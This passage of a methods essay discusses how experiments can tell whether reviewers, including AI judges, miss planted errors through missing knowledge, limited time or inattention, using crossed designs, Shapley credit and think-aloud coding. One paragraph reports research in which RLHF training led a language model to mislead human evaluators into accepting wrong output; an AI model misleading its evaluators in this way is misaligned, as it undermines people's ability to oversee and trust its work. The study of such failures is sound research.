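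Other leaks were harder to spot. In a later experiment, Google's Gemini read the files that contained the rules before giving its answers, and Zietsman had to repeat the test with those files out of reach. Another function loaded a tool for calculating time differences but never used it. After he removed that line, Amazon's reviewer caught the bug in two runs out of five instead of all five. These figures show that small clues can matter, but there were too few runs to tell how much they matter in general.

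Such a leak distorts both the comparison between groups and the explanation of individual misses. Suppose a comment in the payroll code mentions the daily limit, and half the reviewers without the contract read it. If the comment helps them as much as the contract would, the group without the contract will miss the error 60 times in 100 instead of 80. The experimenter thinks nobody in that group has seen the rule, so she will attribute a third of the misses to missing knowledge, (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, when the correct figure for reviewers without the rule is half. She will also record a reviewer who read the comment and still approved the code as lacking the fact, although that reviewer's miss must have had another cause.

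After the rule is removed from the file, an evaluator may still remember it or hold some other belief about what it says. Zietsman planted a bug that swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it in all five runs and each time stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Supplying the correct rule to such a reviewer would test both whether it gives up a false belief and whether it can use a new fact.

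Before the study, the experimenter can check for leaks by showing the payroll file to people who have never seen the contract and asking them how the company counts overtime. If many of them say it counts by the day, the file contains clues to the answer.

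## Changing the time allowed

An experimenter who suspects limited reasoning can keep the reviewers' information the same and change how long they have. The usual way of interpreting the result comes from a 1975 paper by Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow, summarised in *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003). They treat mental work as drawing on resources such as processing effort and memory capacity. Performance is resource-limited if more attention would improve it (Hanover College, *Time Sharing*). It is data-limited if more effort would make no difference because the person's information is inadequate. Someone adding a long column of figures in her head is resource-limited. If one of the figures is illegible, she is data-limited, and more time will not give her the total.

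Norman and Bobrow held that most tasks are resource-limited until the person has done all the processing that can help, and data-limited from then on. As resources increase, performance stays flat until the person has the minimum the task requires, then rises and levels off.

Experimenters use time as a stand-in for resources. If reviewers catch an error more often when they have longer, the misses at short limits suggest limited reasoning or hurried reading. If extra time makes no difference, the misses suggest missing knowledge. *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* argues that many effects psychologists attribute to limited resources are equally likely without them. This objection matters less for a study of misses, because experimenters can show that more time would have prevented a miss without knowing what mental resource the time supplied.

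### A rising curve and a flat one

Suppose the payroll file contains both the weekly overtime sum and an out-of-date pension rate. Every reviewer has the employment contract, which does not mention pensions, and nobody can look anything up. The experimenter randomly assigns 100 reviewers to each of four time limits and gets these invented results:

| Time allowed | Caught the overtime error | Caught the pension error |
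|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 35% | 22% |
| 20 minutes | 55% | 22% |
| 40 minutes | 60% | 22% |

Out of 100 reviewers, 80 miss the overtime error when they have 5 minutes, and 40 miss it when they have 40 minutes. If extra time never causes a miss, allowing 40 minutes would have prevented half of the misses at 5 minutes. For the pension error, about a fifth of reviewers seem to know the current rate and recognise the old one almost at once. The others cannot work out the current rate from the file, however long they have.

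To attribute the rise to limited reasoning, the experimenter has to assume that reviewers with 5 minutes had already read the overtime function, and that the extra minutes gave them only time to think. But some may never have reached it. She could test this by giving another group 5 minutes with that function alone. If half of this group catch the error, most of the rise probably came from having time to reach the function, although showing it alone also hints at where the error is.

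Attributing the flat curve to missing knowledge assumes that reviewers used the extra time, spent some of it on the pension rate, and checked that rate in a way that could have exposed the error. The overtime results partly support the first assumption, since the same people caught more overtime errors when they had longer and so can't all have stopped after 5 minutes.

Showing that a curve is flat also takes far more reviewers than showing that it is steep. With 100 reviewers at each time limit, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gain on the pension error runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 13. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either side of the estimate would take about 1,400 reviewers per limit. With 100 per limit, the experimenter also can't tell whether the overtime curve has levelled off by 20 minutes, because the further gain of 5 points could easily be 0 or 15.

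### Other reasons for a rise

Extra time lets a reviewer remember things. She may recall after 15 minutes that the company changed its pension rate in the spring, which would mean she missed the error at 5 minutes because she hadn't yet recalled a fact she knew. If she has a browser, she can also use the time to look up facts she never knew, and her detection rate will rise even though what she lacked was knowledge rather than reasoning.

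In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 109 medical students, physicians and nurses to answer 16 clinical questions, first from memory and then with a search engine for medical papers. Participants had 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search per question. After searching, they answered 41% of questions correctly when they felt they had too little time (compared with 31% of the same questions from memory), 55% when they felt they had just enough (35% from memory), and 65% when they felt they had more than enough (36% from memory).

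These figures do not measure the effect of time, because van der Vegt and colleagues grouped the answers by how much time participants felt they had, not by the limit they were given. Someone who finds the answer in the first paper she opens will say she had plenty of time. The researchers assigned the limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes at random, so comparing answers across those limits would avoid this problem. Even then, a rise with longer limits would show the value of time to search and read, not of time to reason.

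A reviewer may also become more willing to commit to a judgement the longer she looks. *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) reports a study in which eight mathematics students judged four short arguments for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, so is n. Only one of the arguments was a proof. The students read each argument, then reread all four, and the researchers recorded the students' judgements at the beginning and end of each reading.

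| | Start of first reading | End of first reading | Start of second reading | End of second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Correct judgements rose from 47% to 81% of the total, but this overstates the effect of extra time because the interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" as an answer at the end. Most of the change came from students who had been unsure, while incorrect judgements fell only from 8 to 6. If the students had been forced to guess at the start, they would have got about 4 or 5 of the 9 unsure cases right, for a starting score of about 61%. The improvement would still have been about 20 points.

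Other things changed besides the time. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, asked them questions and explained conventions of proof writing as they worked, and by the second reading they had seen all four arguments. Selden and Selden attribute the improvement largely to these conversations. They set no time limit, and one student spent 15 minutes on the first argument before wrongly accepting it. Another student at first accepted an argument that in effect proved the converse, that if n is divisible by 3, so is n². After the interviewer asked her some questions, she was silent for 30 seconds and then rejected it. Nothing specific the interviewer had said explains her change of mind, so a little more thought may have been enough, but this is one judgement out of 32.

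### Other reasons for a flat curve

More time does little to help an evaluator who is making the wrong kind of check. Most of the errors that the students in Selden and Selden's study detected were local, such as faulty notation, and the students rarely commented on an argument's overall structure. Only two students said that the argument above proved the converse, and they were the only two who had managed to prove the theorem themselves.

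People overseeing AI agents can fail in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent whose code contained a defect. In the first round, 33 of 36 participants evaluated the code further, but only 18 did so in a way relevant to the defect. In the second round, 32 of 35 evaluated it further, 22 of them in a relevant way. Rerunning the example that came with the task, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily reveal the defect. A participant could repeat such checks for an hour and still miss it. If she knew how the code was supposed to behave, the extra time would have failed to help because of her method, not because she lacked knowledge.

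The longest time allowed may also have been too short. In the idealised curve that Smith reproduces from Norman and Bobrow, performance levels off and then climbs again once the person can supply a further minimum of resources. In the payroll review, the best approach might be to write a small program that compares the code with the contract for hundreds of random weeks. If that takes 30 minutes, reviewers given 10 or 20 minutes will do equally badly, and an experiment with a longest limit of 20 minutes will wrongly suggest that they lack a fact.

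### Time allowed, time used and time on the faulty part

A reviewer with 40 minutes may use only 12 of them, and spend 20 seconds of those on the overtime function. The experimenter controls only the time limit, so she should also record when each reviewer finishes and how long each function is on the screen, though screen time doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates the difference with an AI reviewer that could look up figures in documents drafted by another model. When the experimenters told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the documents went out with a wrong figure. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Across all conditions, the reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews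 where it looked up a line that exposed the error, and all 16 misses came from reviews where it looked up no such line. Total effort mattered because it made the right lookup more likely. But the study tested only one model, and its prompt stated what checking and errors would cost.

Telling evaluators to think harder is a poor substitute for measuring the time they spend. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* compared a short and a long reflection procedure, but both groups had the same total time. Students using the long procedure also gave, on average, only three of the six alternative diagnoses it required. The lack of benefit is therefore weak evidence about what more time, or full use of the procedure, would have achieved.

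The same limit can also affect people differently. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* notes that a nurse who normally works fast may feel little pressure from a deadline that is hard for a slower colleague to meet. According to *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students*, students who take longer over exams do as well on average as fast ones if everyone can finish, but a deadline makes the slower ones appear less capable. An experimenter who gives everyone 10 minutes could likewise mistake a slow reader for a weak reasoner. One solution is to time each reviewer on similar files beforehand and set her limit at, say, half or twice her usual time.

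### Trials of fast and slow diagnosis

Medicine has tested the effect of slowing down more often than most fields, because many researchers blamed diagnostic errors on hasty, intuitive thinking. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 written cases to 204 Canadian residents. (This Norman is not the one who worked with Bobrow.) The researchers told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group averaged 69 seconds per case and diagnosed 44.5% correctly, while the careful group averaged 89 seconds and diagnosed 45.0% correctly.

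This looks like a flat curve, and the residents evidently did use more time when asked to. But the quick group took part in 2010 and the reflective group in 2011, so the researchers did not assign residents to groups at random, and a difference between the two years could have hidden a benefit. The comparison also covers only a small part of the curve, and does not show how residents would do with 20 seconds, or with 10 minutes and a textbook.

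Accuracy in both groups correlated moderately with scores on the residents' licensing exam. This fits the idea that knowledge limited their performance, but accuracy correlated with both the problem-solving and written parts of the exam, so the result doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning. Better evidence comes from a 2017 review in which Norman, Monteiro and colleagues found that teaching doctors to recognise biases did not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits.

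Other trials of slowing down have also had disappointing results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which working more slowly and without interruptions did not improve the accuracy of emergency physicians and residents. A randomised trial with trainees and faculty found no benefit even on cases designed to induce bias. Similarly, in the second-look experiment with Swiss physicians, returning to a case without instructions barely helped.

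Making people hurry can still reduce their accuracy. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment with 42 physicians in which the researchers made one group feel that they were under time pressure and falling behind. That group answered faster and less accurately than the control group. Hurrying could hurt accuracy even though slowing down failed to improve it if physicians normally work near the point where extra time adds little accuracy. But the feeling of falling behind may also have distracted the physicians, in which case they would have done better in the same amount of time without the pressure. An experimenter can separate the effect of having less time from the effect of feeling rushed by ending some reviews without warning and showing other reviewers a countdown.

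In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure made emergency physicians significantly faster but had no significant effect (p = 0.09) on whether they considered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. With only about 39 physicians, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real effect.

### Why slow reviews may contain more errors

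In both of Norman and Sherbino's groups, residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. Hard cases take longer and residents get them wrong more often, so this difference doesn't show that thinking for longer causes errors.

Suppose reviewers spend 4 minutes on files with an easy error and catch 90% of them, and 12 minutes on files with a hard error and catch 40%. If they had spent only 4 minutes on the hard ones, they would have caught 20%. The extra time doubled their success on the hard errors, but in the company's records, slow reviews will have missed a larger share of errors than fast ones. Records can also make extra time look helpful when it isn't, for example if conscientious reviewers both read slowly and know the contract better.

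*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones took 129, so the difference does not arise only because better diagnosticians are faster. However, the researchers only measured how long residents took. They randomised which earlier cases residents saw, in an unsuccessful attempt to induce bias. Harder cases could still explain the difference if they took longer and led to more errors.

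Case difficulty remains a plausible explanation, and ruling it out would require setting the time at random for each case. Staal and colleagues think difficulty is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because residents judged their own performance poorly. Their average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy (R² = 0.03). But that figure compares residents with one another, and a resident who is overconfident in general may still slow down when a case is hard for her. The residents also rated the cases they got wrong as more complex, put more effort into them and were less confident about them.

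### Time limits and reasoning budgets in the evaluation of AI

Early research on human evaluators of language models often gave them little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers about long texts or computer programs. After the model was trained on human ratings (RLHF), the evaluators' rate of accepting wrong output rose by 24.1% for the answers and 18.3% for the programs, although the model had not become better at the tasks. The training therefore made errors harder to catch within those time limits. Randomly assigning evaluators to different limits could have measured how many of the extra misses would have disappeared with an hour per item.

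With AI judges, the experimenter can set the amount of reasoning directly and know that the judge learns no new facts while reasoning. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 13 small models mark answers with a budget of either 10 or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments models write in). Eight of the 13 did better with the short budget on mathematics, and eight did better with the long one on general reasoning. On one general reasoning test, which involves working out what pronouns refer to, one model's accuracy rose from 71% with the short budget to 95% with the long one.

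The judges had the correct answer in front of them and often only had to compare two numbers, so the small benefit of a higher token limit on mathematics does not mean that they had reached the limit of their mathematical knowledge. Laddha and colleagues also changed the instructions with the token limit, telling judges with 10 tokens to look only at the final answer and judges with 8,192 to reason step by step. The difference may therefore come from the method as much as from the amount of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges in matched reasoning and non-reasoning modes and found significant gains from reasoning, especially in fields that demand a lot of it.

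Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, spent extra computation on repeating the evaluation. Two models scored their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems many times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They counted an error whenever an incorrect solution scored at least as high as a correct one. If p is the chance of this happening for a given pair, then

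p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. The variance is large when the judge ranks the pair differently from one attempt to the next. When the judge nearly always ranks it wrongly, almost all of the error is bias.

Suppose a judge misranks one pair 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, for an average error of 50%. Averaging many scores for each pair will usually bring the first figure close to 0 and the second close to 100%, which leaves the average error at about 50%. Similarly, if a group of human reviewers has the same average error rate when given more time, the average could hide some errors that the extra time helps them catch and others that it leads them to dismiss.

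In the experiments, variance generally fell as computation increased, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. The models had less bias when they scored several solutions side by side than when they scored each one alone. The same knowledge was available in both cases, so at least part of the error that repetition could not remove came from the method of comparison rather than from missing knowledge.

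## Crossing facts with time when both are needed

If a reviewer lacks both the rule in the employment contract and the few minutes she needs to think of a week with long and short days, giving her only the contract or only more time won't prevent her miss. Two experiments that each changed one of these could find little effect, and the experimenters might conclude that missing knowledge and limited reasoning hardly matter.

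For other misses, either the facts or more time would be enough. Suppose a reviewer could work out the daily overtime rule from old payslips in the files. She would catch the error if she had either the contract or an extra half hour. An experimenter who varies only the facts will blame missing knowledge, while one who varies only the time will blame limited reasoning.

A crossed design gives some evaluators the facts, some more time, some both and some neither. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 100 reviewers of the payroll code to each of these four groups and gets the following invented catch rates:

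| | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 30% | 40% |
| With the contract | 50% | 80% |

Among reviewers with 10 minutes, having the contract prevents 20 of 70 misses, or 29%. Among those with 40 minutes, it prevents 40 of 60, or 67%. If two research teams tested only the contract, one with a short time limit and one with a long one, they would reach different estimates of how much missing knowledge matters, and both would be correct for the reviewers they tested. The effect of extra time also depends on the contract, raising the detection rate by 10 points without it and 30 points with it.

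If the effects of the contract and the time simply added up, the group with both would catch 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%. It caught 80%, so the interaction is 20 points. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) explains that epidemiologists usually add effects in this way, while toxicologists choose a rule that suits how the substances act. One such rule treats two substances as independent chances of causing harm. Here, the contract leaves 5/7 of the misses and the extra time leaves 6/7, so the two together should give a miss rate of 70% × 5/7 × 6/7 ≈ 43%, or a catch rate of 57%. The observed 80% is well above both predictions, but a rate of 58% would have been a negative interaction under the additive rule and a positive one under the independence rule.

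### Dividing the credit

The contract and the extra time together raise the catch rate by 50 points. If the experimenter counts the contract first, it adds 20 points and the time adds 30. If she counts the time first, it adds 10 points and the contract adds 40. The results give no reason to prefer either order, because the reviewers who had both got them together.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. Dust gets only 10.0% if smoking comes first. Eide and Gefeller, whose method the article describes, proposed averaging each cause's credit over all possible orders. Game theorists know this average as the Shapley value, which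 divides the gains from a joint venture among its members. In the payroll experiment it gives

facts = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

time = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

These add up to the full 50. Of the other 50 reviewers in every 100, 30 catch the error without help and 20 miss it regardless.

The Shapley value divides the credit evenly but does not predict what a company would gain. Giving the contract to reviewers who have 10 minutes gains 20 points, and giving it to reviewers who have 40 minutes gains 40. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes that figures like these, which depend on the order of the steps, may be of practical interest when health measures are introduced one after another. The same is true of help for reviewers.

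The averages also don't show whether facts and time interact. Catch rates of 30% with neither, 60% with facts alone, 50% with time alone and 80% with both would give the same 30 points to facts and 20 to time, although neither kind of help would depend on the other. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, recommend presenting the separate and joint effects, which here means publishing all four rates.

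### Six kinds of evaluator and error

The cause of one reviewer's miss depends on what she would have done in each of the four conditions. She would either catch or miss the error in each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Howard and Webster list all 16 for two exposures and a disease. If help never turns a catch into a miss, only six remain:

| Type | When the reviewer catches the error | Share in the example |
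|---|---|---|
| Always caught | In every condition | 30% |
| Facts needed | Whenever she has the contract | 10–20% |
| Time needed | Whenever she has 40 minutes | 0–10% |
| Either suffices | With the contract, 40 minutes or both | 0–10% |
| Both needed | Only with the contract and 40 minutes | 20–30% |
| Never caught | In no condition | 20% |

A type describes a pair of evaluator and error, not a person. The same reviewer might always catch a reversed subtraction but need both facts and time to catch the error in the weekly sum.

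The ranges follow from the four catch rates. Let e be the percentage of reviewers for whom either kind of help suffices. The contract alone adds 20 points, made up of the "facts needed" and "either suffices" types, so "facts needed" is 20 − e. Time alone adds 10 points, so "time needed" is 10 − e. The two together add 50, which leaves

both needed = 50 − (20 − e) − (10 − e) − e = 20 + e

No share can be negative, so e lies between 0 and 10. The four rates cannot narrow this range further, and testing more reviewers would only measure the same rates more precisely.

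At one extreme, 20 reviewers in 100 need only the facts, 10 need only more time, and 20 need both. At the other, 10 need only the facts, none need only more time, 10 need either one, and 30 need both. A company choosing between a contract and a longer deadline would get the same forecast in both cases. But the number of reviewers who missed the error solely because they were rushed could be as high as 10 in 100 or as low as zero.

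Under either account, at least 20 of the 70 reviewers who miss the error without help need both the facts and the time. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* states the general rule that if neither form of protection harms anyone, and nothing confounds the comparison, a positive interaction shows that some people benefit only from the combination. The interaction equals the number of reviewers who need both minus the number for whom either one suffices, which here is (20 + e) − e = 20.

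An interaction of zero therefore doesn't show that nobody needed both, because people who need both can be offset by people for whom either is enough. Pearce and Greenland illustrate this with two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both together. Each exposure alone makes one of them ill, and the combination makes both ill, so the effects add up exactly. The same rates would occur if each person were susceptible to a different exposure and neither needed the combination.

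Facts and time can show a positive interaction even when they help the reviewer in the same way. Howard and Webster discuss a thought experiment, the "sham combination", in which two supposedly different substances are the same. A double dose can have more than twice the effect of a single dose, so the substance seems to interact with itself. Suppose a reviewer would need 45 minutes to find the overtime error using the payslips, and having the contract would save her 10 minutes. She misses the error with 40 minutes and no contract, and with the contract and 10 minutes, but catches it with the contract and 40 minutes. The experimenter would class her as needing both, although another 5 minutes would have been enough without the contract. A reviewer's type therefore depends on how much of each kind of help the experimenter gives.

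### Necessary and sufficient causes

The probability of necessity from the opening section is the chance that a reviewer who lacked the contract and missed the error would have caught it with the contract. Tian and Pearl also use two other quantities, following definitions Pearl gave in 1999. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a reviewer who had the contract and caught the error would have missed it without the contract. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all reviewers who would catch the error with the contract and miss it without.

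Let M₀ be the miss rate without the contract and M₁ the miss rate with it. If the experimenter assigns reviewers at random and the contract never hurts, then

PNS = M₀ − M₁

PN = (M₀ − M₁) / M₀

PS = (M₀ − M₁) / (1 − M₁)

| | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 20% | 40% |
| PN | 29% | 67% |
| PS | 40% | 50% |

The two values of PNS are the 20 and 40 points credited to the contract in the two orders. The credit depends on the order because PNS depends on the time limit. With 10 minutes, the probability of necessity leaves out reviewers who needed both the contract and more time, since they would still have missed the error with the contract alone. With 40 minutes, it includes them but leaves out reviewers for whom either would have been enough, because the extra time has already let them catch the error.

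"Necessary" and "sufficient" swap when the experimenter describes the help instead of the lack of it. If lacking the contract was necessary for a miss, then supplying it would have been sufficient for a catch. Each kind of help is necessary but not sufficient for a catch when a reviewer needs both facts and time, and sufficient but not necessary when either would do. A verdict that names only one cause cannot express this difference.

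Without the assumption that help never hurts, random assignment still limits the PNS of the contract to between 20% and 50% for reviewers with 10 minutes, and between 40% and 60% for those with 40. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives limits for causes with more than two values, so an experimenter can treat the four conditions as one cause with four values. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) narrows such limits by using information about other variables in the causal chain. In the payroll study, these could include each reviewer's score on an earlier knowledge test and whether she tried an uneven week.

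### When help hurts

Looking things up is slow, so reading the contract can leave a reviewer too little time for the overtime function. In *An exploratory study into the effect of time-restricted internet access*, 30 minutes of internet access during a test was enough for medical trainees to change an average of only 8 of 150 answers.

Facts can also mislead people who are in a hurry. In the search experiment by van der Vegt and colleagues, participants who felt short of time were more likely than the others to replace a right answer with a wrong one after searching. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, accuracy was 49% without help, 75% with one kind of checklist and 43% with another. The drop to 43% could easily be chance, but the contrast between the checklists shows that the benefit of one can't be assumed for another.

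If the contract or extra time can make some reviewers miss an error they would otherwise catch, the share who need both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The upper limit is 50% because anyone who needs both must miss the error with the contract alone, and only half do. The share could be zero because the 50% who catch the error with the contract alone and the 40% who catch it with time alone could be different reviewers. Together they would make up 90% of reviewers, which could include all of the 80% who catch the error with both. If more than 90% had caught it with both, some reviewers must have needed the combination, whether or not the contract or extra time ever causes a miss. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived statistical tests of this kind and showed that more powerful ones are available when effects run in only one direction.

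If any catch rate falls when the experimenter adds help, that suggests the help harmed some reviewers, but a rise doesn't rule harm out. Out of 100 reviewers, the contract could help 25 catch an error they would have missed and distract 5 who would have caught it, and the rate would still rise by 20 points. Letting reviewers read the contract before the clock starts prevents the most obvious harm, which is lost review time.

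### How many reviewers an interaction takes

With 100 reviewers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the contract's average effect runs from 21 to 39 points. The interval for the interaction is twice as wide, from 2 to 38, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the experimenter needs about 19 reviewers per group for the contract's 30-point average effect and about 170 per group for the 20-point interaction. If the group with both caught only 70%, the interaction would be 10 points and she would need over 700 per group. Pearce and Greenland mention low statistical power at typical sample sizes as a standard objection to this kind of analysis.

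Chance also widens the ranges for the six types. The "either suffices" share can't exceed the gain from time alone, which is 10 points in the example. But with 100 reviewers per group, the true gain could be as high as 23 points. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) gives a method for choosing sample sizes for estimating probabilities like PN and PNS.

An experimenter who can't recruit enough people to test the interaction still loses nothing by crossing the factors. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, tested time and checklists separately on the 36 fourth-year trainees in oral surgery at five centres in Peshawar. They gave half the trainees 15 minutes for ten written cases and the other half 30 minutes. For another ten cases, they divided the trainees again and gave half of them checklists of possible diagnoses. Neither kind of help made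 a significant difference. If they had crossed the two on one set of cases, each comparison would still have been 18 trainees against 18, and the four groups of nine would have given a rough indication of whether checklists help only when trainees have enough time.

The time limits in that study were also too long to test a shortage of time. The fast group took 52 seconds per case and the slow group 68, or about 9 and 11 minutes for all ten. On average, even the group with 30 minutes would have finished within 15 minutes.

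### Testing the same reviewer in several conditions

Testing one reviewer in all four conditions would reveal her type, but she can't search afresh for the weekly sum after finding it, or forget the contract after reading it. Adding help in steps doesn't solve this. If she misses the error and then finds it after receiving the contract, the experimenter can no longer test whether extra time alone would have been enough.

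The experimenter can instead give each reviewer four files with different errors, one file in each condition. Each error should depend on a different rule, so that a fact supplied for one file doesn't help with the next. She should also vary which file goes with which condition and the order of the files, because reviewers learn and tire. This design needs fewer reviewers because it removes differences between them from the comparison, but it still doesn't reveal any reviewer's type, since each reviewer sees each error in only one condition.

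Van der Vegt and colleagues rotated the time limits in this way, and each participant answered four to six questions under each limit. They did not rotate the facts, since everyone answered from memory before searching. They accept that some people may have reached the right answer just by thinking about the question again, but expect that this affected all the time limits equally. That seems doubtful, since someone with 9 minutes has more time to reconsider than someone with 3.

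An AI reviewer can start each check afresh, so the experimenter can run all four conditions on the same error, with a reasoning budget in place of minutes. If the model always catches the error with the contract alone, always catches it with the larger budget alone and never catches it when given neither, then either suffices, and e is no longer unknown for that error. If the verdict changes from run to run, the experiment gives four probabilities for each error, one per condition, instead of a type. People may be just as changeable, and Pearce and Greenland describe models in which each person has only a certain chance of responding, but an experimenter can't measure those chances by showing a person the same error many times.

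### Adding attention as a third factor

A reviewer who has the contract and 40 minutes may still spend that time on the tax tables. To include attention in the design, the experimenter needs a way to change it without supplying facts about the error. A warning might do this, though it can also lower the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error. *First Come First Served* (2022) changed the order of the files. It planted two unrelated defects in a five-file code change, without telling participants, and randomly assigned them to see one faulty file first and the other last, or the reverse. It recorded which defects each person found and how long each file was on the screen.

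Crossing file order with the contract and the time limit makes eight groups. If the contract helps only when the overtime file comes first, reviewers who see that file last are missing the error through inattention as well as lack of knowledge. But under a short limit, the last file also gets less time, so the experimenter has to compare reviewers who spent similar amounts of time on the overtime file, or give each file its own time limit.

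The results become harder to interpret with each factor. Three kinds of help can be credited in six orders, and the Shapley value can still average over them. But even if help never hurts, adding the third kind raises the number of response types from 6 to 20, and the eight catch rates leave 11 quantities undetermined instead of one. Researchers can still use a three-way experiment to forecast what each combination of help would achieve, but they learn much less about how many reviewers missed the error for each combination of reasons.

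Research on auditors suggests that attention or effort may help only when other conditions hold. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* describes a 1999 study in which Tan and Kao concluded that making auditors accountable for their judgements improves their performance on complex tasks if they have both high knowledge and high problem-solving ability. An experiment that tested accountability alone on less capable auditors would have found little benefit, and might have led researchers to rule out inattention as a cause of errors.

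### Few real experiments cross the two

No published code-review experiment seems to cross the facts given to reviewers with the time they are allowed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier controlled experiments on code review, such as tests of gamified tools and of software that splits a large change into parts. Its own experiment compared reviews by 29 professionals with and without an automatically generated review to start from.

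*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a literature review, describes an experiment on program maintenance by Ramanujan and colleagues that comes closer. Time pressure shortened the work by 20% when the programs had no documentation and made no difference when they did. The effect of time pressure therefore depended on the information available, but this result is about how fast people worked, not how many errors they caught.

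A randomized trial in medicine crossed access to facts with time, although it used an exam. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to a closed-book or open-book exam, with either the typical time or extra time. The extra time was 15 minutes, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). Open-book physicians could consult UpToDate, an online medical reference, and took an average of 110 seconds per question, compared with 79 for the closed-book groups. The questions also separated strong from weak physicians slightly better in the open-book format, perhaps because using a reference well takes knowledge. But Lipner and colleagues were testing whether an open-book exam still measures the same ability, not how facts and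 time combine, and answering a question is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's answer.

In tax research, the interaction may run the other way. Spilker (1995), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Knowledge on Key Word Selection Behavior*, had tax professionals and graduate students choose search terms for a partnership tax problem. Those with procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do the task) responded better to time pressure than those without it. If many people could manage with either knowledge or ample time, an experimenter would expect knowledge to matter most when time is short. However, professionals and students differ in more than tax knowledge, and choosing search terms is only the first step in finding an error.

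## Having the evaluator think aloud

Catch rates cannot show which reviewers tried a week with uneven hours and which never thought of one. A verbal protocol, the recorded and coded speech of someone thinking aloud during a task, can provide some of this information for each reviewer. If a reviewer reads the overtime line, says that the contract counts hours by the day, and then decides that the two rules are equivalent, the experimenter can tell that her mistake was in the inference.

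To infer why a reviewer missed an error from what she said while checking the code, the experimenter has to assume that talking did not change how she checked it, that her words match what she was thinking, and that she said enough to rule out other causes. The person who codes her speech must also avoid inferring a cause that her words don't support.

### Collecting and coding the speech

The experimenter asks the reviewer to say what she is thinking as she checks the file, without explaining her thoughts. The reviewer first practises on something unrelated, such as multiplying two numbers in her head. During the review, the experimenter speaks only to remind her to keep talking if she falls silent, because a question such as "Are you happy with the overtime function?" would give her a hint. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) used the reminder "Please tell me what you are thinking" in *The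 validity of verbal protocols* and needed it about once in 50 problems.

An assistant transcribes the recording, marks the pauses, notes which part of the file was on the screen, and divides the speech into units of about one statement each. Coders label each unit from a list written before anyone read the transcripts. For the payroll code, the labels might include reading a line, recalling a rule, trying an example and expressing doubt. Coders then use written rules to infer a cause from the labels, because without such rules they can always find a remark that seems to explain the miss. For instance, a coder may record limited reasoning as the cause only if the reviewer stated the daily rule, discussed the overtime line and drew a false conclusion about it.

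Two coders should work separately, so that the experimenter can measure how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders classify 100 misses and agree on 80. Each attributes 60 to inattention, 30 to missing knowledge and 10 to limited reasoning. Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of misses, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63. A high kappa shows that the coders apply the rules similarly, but they could both be making the same mistakes.

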